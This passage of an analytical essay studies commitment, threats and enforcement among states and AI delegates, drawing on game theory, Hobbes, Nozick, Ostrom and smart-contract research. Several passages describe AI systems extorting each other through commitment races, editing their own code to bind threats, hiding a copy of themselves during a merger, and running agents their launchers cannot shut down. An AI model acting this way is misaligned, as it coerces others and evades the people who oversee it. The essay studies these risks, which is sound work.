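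New chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML builds all the machines for the most advanced chipmaking, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at these companies could register each chip before it disappeared. Checking its location afterwards is harder. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that chips could signal their location at an affordable cost. This would give investigators leads but has significant shortcomings. An American bill to require location checks was still being considered in November. The US chip industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but a congressman said that NVIDIA had privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia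 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The two leading AI powers have so far agreed on much less than this. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Researchers from both countries are at least working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out several approaches that differ in maturity and need further testing.

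Even perfect monitoring does not settle what happens after a breach, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response. If B discovers in the second period of the example that A has broken its promise, B has only a 10% chance of winning a war and can do little about the breach. B needs the warning while it is still strong enough to act. Accurate information can also make war more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and therefore less willing to accommodate him.

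### Disarming in small steps

States could also spread out the large shift in power that causes the problem. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the second period and to 0.1 in the third. B becomes as weak as before, but one period later. By fighting in the second period, B could get 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. A can therefore offer B 0.9, then 0.5, then nothing. B gets 1.4 in total, as much as it would from war, so a slightly better offer keeps the peace. No contract or enforcer is necessary, because in each period A has to offer B at least what B could still get by fighting.

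Powell shows how small such steps must be in a model where the two sides bargain indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both sides are very patient, a single shift in the chance of winning leads to war when it exceeds d/(1 − d). For a war that destroys 10% of the value, the limit is about 11 percentage points. More destructive wars allow larger steps, which may be one reason nuclear powers have managed to reduce their arsenals in stages.

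A must also be unable to take several steps at once. If B accepts 0.9 in the first period and its chance of winning then drops straight to 0.1, B gets only 0.1 more, and A ends up with 2 instead of 1.6. Gradual disarmament therefore depends on monitoring that detects a sudden build-up before it is complete. With AI, the build-up could be very fast, because better AI systems can help develop their successors. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops AI far more capable than people.

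The last steps of disarmament are the hardest to monitor. When two states have 1,000 warheads each, ten hidden ones make little difference, but if both have supposedly given up all their warheads, ten could decide a war. Inspections therefore have to become more accurate as disarmament proceeds. Monitoring AI is similarly difficult even if nobody disarms, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous system. A hidden data centre too small to matter today could be large enough in a few years, so inspectors would have to find smaller ones over time.

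## Commitment as a means of threat

A state that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to attack unless its neighbour hands over a province. Schelling's house buyer used commitment in a milder version of this second way when he made a bet that stopped him from paying more than $16,000. Any technology that makes machines' promises more credible will also make their threats more credible.

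### The advantage of committing first

The game of Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player either yields or dares, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Daring is better against someone who yields (4 instead of 3), and yielding is better against someone who dares (1 instead of 0). In one equilibrium, A dares and B yields, and in another, B dares and A yields. In a third, each player dares half the time, so they crash in one game out of four and get 2 each on average.

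If A visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, B does best to yield, so A gets 4 and B gets 1. But if B throws out its own at the same moment, neither can turn and both get 0.

Deciding whether to commit early is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose both players will yield if neither commits. Then each gets 3 if neither commits and 0 if both do, and if only one commits, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. These are the same payoffs as in the table, so the ability to commit has only moved the problem to an earlier decision. A player does better by committing whenever the chance that the other will commit is below one half.

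### The commitment race

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who judge actions only by their expected consequences are under constant pressure to commit early. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. An agent has the advantage if the other one learns of its commitment before making its own, so "early" refers to this order rather than to clock time.

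Such agents would collectively gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing first, so they may bind themselves while they still know too little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punish anyone who bullies them, but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's request as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively, but thinks software makes the danger greater. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she had no way to bind herself to do it. An AI system might need only to edit its own code to make a devastating commitment.

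One objection is that agents can commit conditionally. Each of two AI systems could demand 60% of a resource but back down if it finds that the other has committed to an incompatible demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, replies in its 2026 research agenda that each might fear a rival would exploit its willingness to back down by making a high demand. Each would then prefer to commit unconditionally. If commitments take time to verify, both could commit to demanding 60% before either sees the other's commitment.

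Another objection is that agents can refuse to reward commitments made to exploit them. If A knows that B will dare against anyone who has committed to daring, A has no reason to commit, because doing so would bring A 0 instead of 4. This policy deters A only if A learns of it before committing. A may already have committed, betting that B had a different policy, and B then has to give up a payoff of 1 to carry out the refusal.

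Two players with this policy get 3 each in Chicken, where the fair outcome is obvious, but many real disputes have no obviously fair outcome. Suppose two farmers, A and B, share a well, and A owns 60% of the land. A's delegate thinks it fair to divide the water by acreage, while B's delegate thinks it fair to divide it equally and will wreck the pump if anyone demands more than half. When A's delegate demands 60%, B's delegate wrecks the pump and both farmers lose their water, even though both delegates sincerely oppose extortion.

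Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a softer rule, under which B's delegate accepts the 60–40 split with a probability just below 5/6. A would then expect slightly less than 50% of the water by demanding 60%, and so would gain nothing from the demand. If A made the demand anyway, the pump would still survive nearly five times out of six. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first claimed that an agent can resist such influence by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying only that the method could stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster.

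### Extortion between programs that read each other

Code reading does not remove this problem. Programs can sustain outcomes in which a player gets barely more than the security level, which is 1 in Chicken. Suppose both players submit the same program, which makes B always yield and A dare 95% of the time. On average, B gets 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 and A gets 3.95.

The text also makes each program dare if the other player has submitted anything else. A player who switches alone therefore gets at most 1, which keeps the lopsided outcome stable. If B switched to a program that dares, A would lose 3.95 in the crash, but B cannot count on A backing down to avoid it.

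B could publish the same text with the roles reversed. If each player submits the text that favours itself, the texts do not match, so both programs dare and both players get 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a similar failure between two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each expects the other's program to back down when it reads a program that insists on one time slot, so each submits such a program and the meeting never takes place. The programs read each other perfectly, but each assistant had to choose its program without knowing what the other would submit.

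Learning agents have found lopsided agreements by themselves. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

### Smart contracts that move first

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree that branches wherever a player has a choice. A player who deploys a smart contract in effect cuts off some of their own future branches. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, because the player can always deploy an empty contract that cuts nothing.

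*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) turns the earlier paper's worked example into a story. B has a coin worth 1 and can either keep it or give it to A. A can then do nothing or start a nuclear war that destroys them both.

1. Without contracts, A would not start a war that also destroys A. B knows this and keeps the coin.
2. Suppose A first deploys a contract that removes the option of doing nothing if B keeps the coin.
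3. B now has to choose between losing the coin and being destroyed, so B hands it over. The war never happens.

If B had moved first, with a contract that made it impossible to give the coin away, A would have had nothing to gain from a threat.

A first contract can also punish the other player for deploying the wrong second contract. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. The letter would then provoke the attack it was supposed to deter. Rice's theorem does not prevent this kind of threat, because the enemy can demand one exact text and check for it, without having to work out what an arbitrary program does.

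They found such an attack on a published escrow contract for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of a file, both sides pay deposits, and the seller sends the file. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the hashes, and a buyer who complained falsely loses the deposit. Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 30. The seller deploys a second contract that sends the right file only if the buyer has committed to disputing the delivery. A buyer who complies ends up with 100 − 60 − 30 = 10, and one who refuses gets 0, so the buyer complies.

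The seller gets 60 either way, so the attack appeals only to a seller who wants to hurt the buyer. It also works only on a buyer who can make binding commitments, because no other buyer could comply with the demand. Schelling's "power to make a promise" therefore makes the buyer vulnerable here. A second escrow design resists the attack by leaving disputes to an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forces a false dispute might lose it.

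It can be very hard to work out what such contracts will do to a game. A player with 40 choices between two moves can keep both moves open or rule out either one at each point, which gives up to 3⁴⁰ possible contracts, or about 12 billion billion. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give these results:

| Contracts | Can players see every earlier move? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
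| 2 | Yes | Fast: time grows with the tree's size multiplied by its number of endings |
| 3 | Yes | Conjectured to be NP-complete |
| 1, with three players | No | NP-complete |
| No limit | Yes | PSPACE-hard |

All known methods for solving NP-complete problems take exponentially growing time in the worst case, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult. Many real games may be easier than the worst case. Still, a delegate in a market full of contracts could not count on noticing every trap, and a more capable rival would notice more of them.

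These attacks come from mathematical models, but contracts that buy votes are an established business. Since 2021, a service called Votium has let projects pay token holders who vote to direct an exchange's rewards to those projects. Users openly call these payments bribes, but they involve no coercion because voters are free to refuse. Sun and colleagues describe a less voluntary practice, in which whoever arranges a blockchain's transactions sees other people's orders before they are final and inserts one just ahead of them to take some of their profit. They expect AI agents to compete to move first, perhaps by flooding a network so that nobody else's commitment gets through.

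### Making failed threats less harmful

Some remedies are meant to limit the damage when bargaining fails, on the assumption that agents will bargain aggressively. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes giving delegates instructions that leave every player at least as well off as under the default instructions, however the delegates would have played. The paper calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

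In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. By default, their delegates raise armies and then either demand the desert or refrain. The countries could instead tell the delegates to raise no armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war:

| Delegates' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates act on, without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
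|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain the same way, but a clash no longer leads to war. If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

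Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. The instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, because when only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the unarmed country gets −5. Each country must therefore verify that the other has no hidden army, which is the monitoring problem from the previous section. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that rely on promises others can check afterwards.

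Chicken has no unarmed version that the players could play instead. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses an outside bettor instead. With the payoffs in the table above, A and B would both commit to yield, which earns them 6 in total, and then play Chicken on slips of paper to decide how to divide it. If both write "dare", each must end up with 0, so the bettor receives all 6. If only one does, that player gets 4, the other gets 1 and the bettor gets the remaining 1. If neither does, each keeps 3.

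If both players dare half the time, this arrangement is worth 6/4 + 1/2 = 2 to the bettor, who pays for it in advance. A and B split the 2, so each gets 1 more than in ordinary Chicken, whatever they write. They cannot keep the 6 after a clash, because daring would then cost less and they would play differently. The bettor must have no influence on the game, and the players must make no other commitments before the sale. The scheme works only for transferable payoffs, such as money.

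DiGiovanni and colleagues build the remedy into programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default policy and a set of fallback outcomes it would accept. If the two defaults would produce an inefficient outcome and the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken that payoff is 1, so the guarantee prevents the crash but may leave a player with no more than it would get by giving in to a threat.

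The guarantee could also encourage aggression. If a clash gives each player 1 instead of 0, daring is never worse than yielding. If both players still dared half the time, their average payoff would rise from 2 to 2.25, but if both responded by always daring, it would fall to 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players do not expect others to bargain harder against a program because it renegotiates. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a related condition, that an agent's demands are the same as if the other side had not taken part. To check this, the other side must verify what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. That might be possible with a short program, but probably not with a large neural network. The group also says one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

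Surrogate goals are meant for one-sided threats. Oesterheld proposed them in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a farmer worries that a criminal will threaten to burn down the barn. The farmer could design a delegate to care about a worthless file slightly more than about the barn. The criminal would then do better to threaten the file, since deleting it is easier than arson and the delegate is at least as likely to pay. If the delegate refuses, the farmer loses only the file.

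The criminal must be able to verify that the delegate would pay to save the file and that the farmer cannot overrule it. The farmer probably also has to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly the delegate should bargain. A farmer who knows that only a file is at stake might order the delegate never to pay, and the criminal would then go back to threatening the barn. Even when the method works, the farmer pays extortionists as often as before.

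### What a sovereign can refuse to enforce

Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are binding where there is no sovereign. Even in a commonwealth, he wrote, someone who promises a thief money to spare his life must pay until the civil law discharges him. The sovereign makes the civil law and so can release the victim. The computers that run a blockchain check only whether a signature is valid, so they accept one made at gunpoint.

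A sovereign can also cancel the commitment behind a threat. If a court voided A's contract in the coin story, A would again be free to do nothing, and B could safely keep the coin. Courts can do this without predicting how every dispute would end. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies when someone who sets the rules can be sure that one game will turn out better than another, even though each could end in several ways.

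Leskelä's arbitrator, which only verifies commitments, would make threats as credible as promises. It could decline to certify threats, but it would then have to distinguish a threat from hard bargaining, which the two farmers at the well disagreed about. A court might also misjudge the difference, but its ruling would bind both farmers, and the pump would survive. However, the sovereign behind the court can make threats too, and nobody has the power to void them.

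## Whether contracts among agents end by creating an enforcer

Delegates who wanted a power strong enough to void threats would have to create it by agreement, and that agreement would have to hold before the power existed. Hobbes faced the same difficulty with his sovereign.

### The covenant before the sword

When people make the covenant that creates Hobbes's sovereign, there is no sovereign yet, so his own argument implies that any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant. An earlier enforcer could hold them to it, but creating that enforcer would have required an earlier covenant, and so on without end. Suppose a hundred farmers agree to hand their weapons to a guardian. Each does best if the other 99 disarm while he keeps his gun, so nobody wants to go first.

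Hobbes also describes sovereigns who gain power by conquest. The defeated promise obedience in return for their lives, and the victor already has the force to make them keep that promise. This avoids the regress, but it lets the strongest party rule on its own terms, which is what the delegates were trying to prevent.

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), looks for a way out in people's characters. He argues that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others of the same kind, provided that people can partly see each other's dispositions. Let p be the chance that two such people recognise each other and cooperate, q the chance that one of them cooperates with a cheat by mistake, and r their share of the population. In all other encounters both sides defect. With the payoffs of the running example, keeping agreements beats cheating if

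p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

If half the population keeps agreements, p must be more than 2.5 times q. Delegates that read each other's code could probably reach that ratio in everyday trade. But handing over weapons raises the temptation to cheat. If a successful cheat gains 1,000 instead of 5, p must be more than 500 times q.

Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) argues that people can create a sovereign without keeping any promise against their interests. The farmers may disagree about who should be guardian, but each would rather obey a rival's candidate than go on fighting, so they only have to settle on the same person. Once enough of them expect the rest to obey Anne, each is better off obeying too, because anyone who disobeys faces all the others. However, Anne's power lasts only as long as those expectations do, which makes her weaker than the sovereign Hobbes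 wanted. Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) describes the opposite danger, a tyrant whom everybody hates but who stays in power because each subject expects the others to obey.

Hampton's answer suits machines better than Gauthier's, because a program can make its obedience depend on other programs. Delegates could all submit the same program, which obeys a chosen guardian once 60% of them have submitted it. A similar program could quickly remove Kavka's tyrant or put such a tyrant in power.

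### How protection agencies could turn into a state

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that a state could emerge even if nobody planned one. It starts from people who have rights but no government:

1. Neighbours agree to defend one another. This keeps everybody on call, so some people start firms that sell protection.
2. Clients of two firms fall out, and the firms reach opposite verdicts. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each firm has its own territory. If the firms are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court, which joins them into one system.
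3. Each territory therefore ends up with one dominant agency or federation.
4. A few independents still enforce their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods that it considers unreliable or does not know. Nozick thinks anybody may resist such punishment, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to do so every time.
5. The agency owes the independents compensation, and the cheapest form is to protect them against its own clients. It now has a near-monopoly on force and protects everyone in the territory, which makes it a minimal state.

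The second step depends on an unusual feature of protection. A second-best car still drives, but a second-best protection agency loses its clients' disputes.

Murray Rothbard, an economist and anarchist, objected in 1977 that no real state had begun this way. He expected agencies to agree on arbitrators and appeals in advance, and saw no reason this would merge them into one. He also denied that risk alone entitles an agency to ban somebody's procedures. In the same year, Roy Childs argued that Nozick's minimal state could lose its monopoly through steps as innocent as those that created it. If a new agency copies the state's procedures exactly, the state cannot call them unreliable and has to let the agency compete.

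Verification supports both objections. If an independent's delegate can prove which procedure it follows, the method is no longer unknown, and the ban in the fourth step loses much of its justification. Agencies that can bind themselves to arbitration also have less need to fight. But the economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that agencies able to cooperate on arbitration could also form a cartel and shut out newcomers. Machine commitments would help the cartel too, by exposing any member that broke the agreement.

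Rothbard's account fits disputes over money in escrow, because an agency that loses the case cannot simply take the deposit back. But in a dispute over land, a stronger agency can still ignore the ruling, even if everyone has thoroughly verified the arbitrator, so Nozick's prediction seems better there.

### Experiments with and without a sword

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested Hobbes's claim. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid five cents a token, and a shared pool, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool, but self-interested members would put in a total of 64.

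The researchers varied whether participants could talk, and whether they could pay a fee to fine someone else. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports the results for the harder version, in which each person had 25 tokens a round:

| Rules | Average share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | −3% |
| Talking before every round | 62% |
| Fines only | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the improvement |
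| One conversation, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Groups that wrote their own agreement and set their own fines | 93% |
| Groups that declined to write one | 56% |

Talking alone kept people to their agreements far more often than Hobbes would have predicted. Participants who talked before every round broke their promises only 13% of the time, although nobody could tell who had broken them. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a defector comply again. When people could fine each other but not talk, some took revenge on those they suspected of having fined them.

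Talking also worked better than fines in later experiments. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that informal agreements worked well, but fines did not increase cooperation with or without an agreement. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar result from a computerised world in which people gathered tokens.

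The best result in Ostrom's table still came from an agreement that participants enforced themselves with fines. The groups that broke only 4% of their promises had chosen to write an agreement, so they may have been more cooperative from the start. Only six groups had the choice, and two declined. The laboratory also did part of an enforcer's work, since its software collected every fine and prevented participants from stealing each other's tokens or leaving with the pool.

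The participants sat face to face, in small groups, for many rounds. Delegates may have only the many rounds, and being insulted might not bother them. Ostrom notes in *Beyond Markets and States* that isolated, anonymous people overharvest, and most agents that meet online are both isolated and anonymous. In a 1997 experiment by Peter Deadman, simple artificial agents that could not talk also overused the pool, in much the same boom-and-bust pattern as people.

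### Judges who could not compel payment

Medieval trade fairs seem to offer evidence about strangers. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled merchants who never meet the same partner twice and so cannot punish a cheat themselves. A judge keeps records but has no police:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee Q to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
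2. If neither has one, they trade. Honest trade is worth 1 to each, and a successful cheat gets α, which is more than 1.
3. A victim can pay C to complain, but only after paying for the check in the first step. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
4. The cheat may refuse. The judge then records the unpaid judgment, and nobody deals honestly with that trader again.

Let F be what it costs the cheat to pay the damages, and δ the weight each trader gives to the next trade. The damages must at least cover the victim's cost of complaining, and honesty also requires

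(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ F ≥ α − 1.

The left side is the value of all future trade, which the cheat loses by refusing to pay. The right side is the gain from cheating. In one of the paper's examples, cheating brings 7, an honest trade brings 1, the check costs a third of that honest profit (Q = 1/3), and δ is 0.9. Future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, which equals the gain from cheating, so damages that cost the cheat 6 are just enough to deter cheating and still small enough to be worth paying. An automated register that cut Q to 0.01 would raise the value of future trade to about 8.9. The judge might also demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to spoil their records, but the model still works under some threats of this kind because the judge has valuable business to protect.

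The model replaces the small group with a register, but every trader must still expect to trade often under the same name. The model is poorly supported as history. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that casts doubt on whether the merchants' legal code existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, show that the supposedly private judges at the most famous fairs were officials of the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s these officials could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people, and merchants could appeal to higher state courts. When a French nobleman seized the goods of merchants on their way to the fairs in 1149, the count offered to help the regent of France in a military campaign against the nobleman.

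The same kind of power also ruined the fairs. France annexed Champagne in 1285, and on 2 January 1297 royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the crown's benefit. By about 1315 the fairs were in serious decline. The register could work without force in theory, but the merchants at Champagne were backed by a state and had no defence when it turned on them.

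### Arbitrators, networks of trust and merged agents

Highly capable agents might have options that merchants did not. Leskelä suggests that several agents of similar ability could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to verify their commitments. Since they would all watch the construction, none could secretly bias the result. To remain more capable than the agents as they improved, the arbitrator would have to keep growing, using resources they supplied. Those resources might be worth more than the agents gain from trade, though the arbitrator could need less once they had made their most valuable agreements.

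An arbitrator this capable could become dangerous to the agents it serves. Hu and Rong cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority, which is a recognised right to act, and control, which force or technology can provide without that right. The arbitrator would start with only authority. If it could use its abilities to gain control of weapons or infrastructure, only its builders' design choices would keep it from becoming a sovereign. Leskelä considers a world with a central punisher no longer truly multipolar, and a small change to the arbitrator might be enough to create such a world.

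A network of partial trust avoids a single centre. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they share many components, and B and C do because of their history. A and C can then make agreements through B. But trust weakens along the chain. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links is right about 59% of the time.

Intermediaries also gain bargaining power. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a formula that divides the gains from cooperation according to who connects whom. If a deal between A and C is worth 6 and only B can connect them, each of the three gets 2. If A and C could verify each other directly, they would get 3 each and B would get nothing. B therefore has a reason to keep them from connecting without it, and an agent that connects most pairs could become as hard to avoid as Nozick's dominant agency.

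The most drastic option removes the need for promises. The computer engineer Wei Dai has discussed how two AI systems might merge into one successor that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. They build it together, check its code, transfer everything they own to it and shut down. If A's goal has weight w and B's has 1 − w, the successor chooses whatever maximises

wU_A + (1 − w)U_B,

where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves each original goal. With equal weights, it values joint cooperation in the running example at 3, one-sided defection at 2.5 and joint defection at 1, so it cooperates. If w exceeds 0.6, it values A's defection against a cooperating B at more than 3 and would always sacrifice B's interests. B would refuse that merger, because B can secure 1 alone. Even fair weights may not suffice if A and B hold different beliefs. Critch showed in 2017 that an efficient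 successor must then give more weight over time to whichever side's predictions come true.

Hobbes called the commonwealth "a real unity of them all, in one and the same person", and a merger of the agents would make this literally true. But one agent must still perform its side first. If A transfers its assets and B keeps a hidden copy of itself with a few weapons, the successor would have an enemy from the start. Transferring assets in small steps would limit the loss but not reveal the copy.

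| Arrangement | Who could overpower it | Is it already a central enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint arbitrator | Its builders together while it is unarmed, perhaps nobody later | No, but it could become one |
| Network of trust | Any agent stronger than the members who would resist it | No, unless most links run through one agent |
| Merged successor | Outsiders, or a hidden remnant of a former member | Yes, for everything its members used to own |

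Merging also puts pressure on other agents to merge. If A and B combine and become stronger than C, C needs allies too, and joining A and B may be its easiest protection. Dai argued in 2019 that advanced AI would greatly increase economies of scale by removing the conflicts of interest that make large organisations inefficient. That would make Nozick's dominant agency more likely among AIs than among human firms, where a merged company still has employees who disagree.

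### People whom no contract covers

Each of these arrangements serves the parties that entered it. If two upstream farms agree to divide a stream between them and keep the agreement fully, a third farm downstream can still get no water. Nozick's dominant agency at least has a moral duty to compensate the independents it restricts, but nothing in the fights that made it dominant forces it to pay.

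Ostrom's successful communities also excluded newcomers. Their rules tended to admit users who lived permanently nearby and had a long-term stake in the resource, because such people were easier to trust, which was sensible for a fishing village. Refusal to trade can also punish the innocent. In 1242–3, after people from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants bound for Champagne, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant from his fairs unless the victims received compensation. Delegates could similarly refuse to deal with all the customers of one AI company after a single agent cheated.

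Poverty can exclude people even from a bargain open to everybody. Suppose a factory gains 100 from releasing smoke that does 150 of harm to a neighbour who has 20 in savings. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbour's delegate can offer at most 20, so the smoke continues. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer at least 150, which is more than it gains, so the smoke stops. Even perfect bargaining cannot determine which of them starts with the right. In a merged successor, a person's weight would probably depend on what their delegate brought to the merger, and somebody with a weight of zero would count only if the others cared about them.

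Outsiders harmed by an agent may also find nobody to hold responsible. Hu and Rong describe agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, pay for their own computing and run on systems designed to resist interference. On the Spore.fun platform, agents can create other agents, and the people who launch them cannot shut them down on their own. Responsibility is spread across designers, infrastructure providers and token holders. A contract that nobody can override reassures those who signed it, but others may have no remedy if it harms them.

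Recent proposals for personal AI agents differ over whether a state should provide that remedy. In Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), agents negotiate over the everyday harms people cause each other, while the state sets and enforces the outer limits. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also keeps human oversight, and suggests giving each user's agents the same initial budget so that the rich do not win every auction. An equal budget would help the factory's neighbour, but somebody would have to issue it and stop people from claiming it twice. *The Agent Economy* goes furthest towards replacing the state, because it uses smart contracts in place of courts. The downstream farmer would have nowhere to complain, because she is not a party to the contract that took her water.
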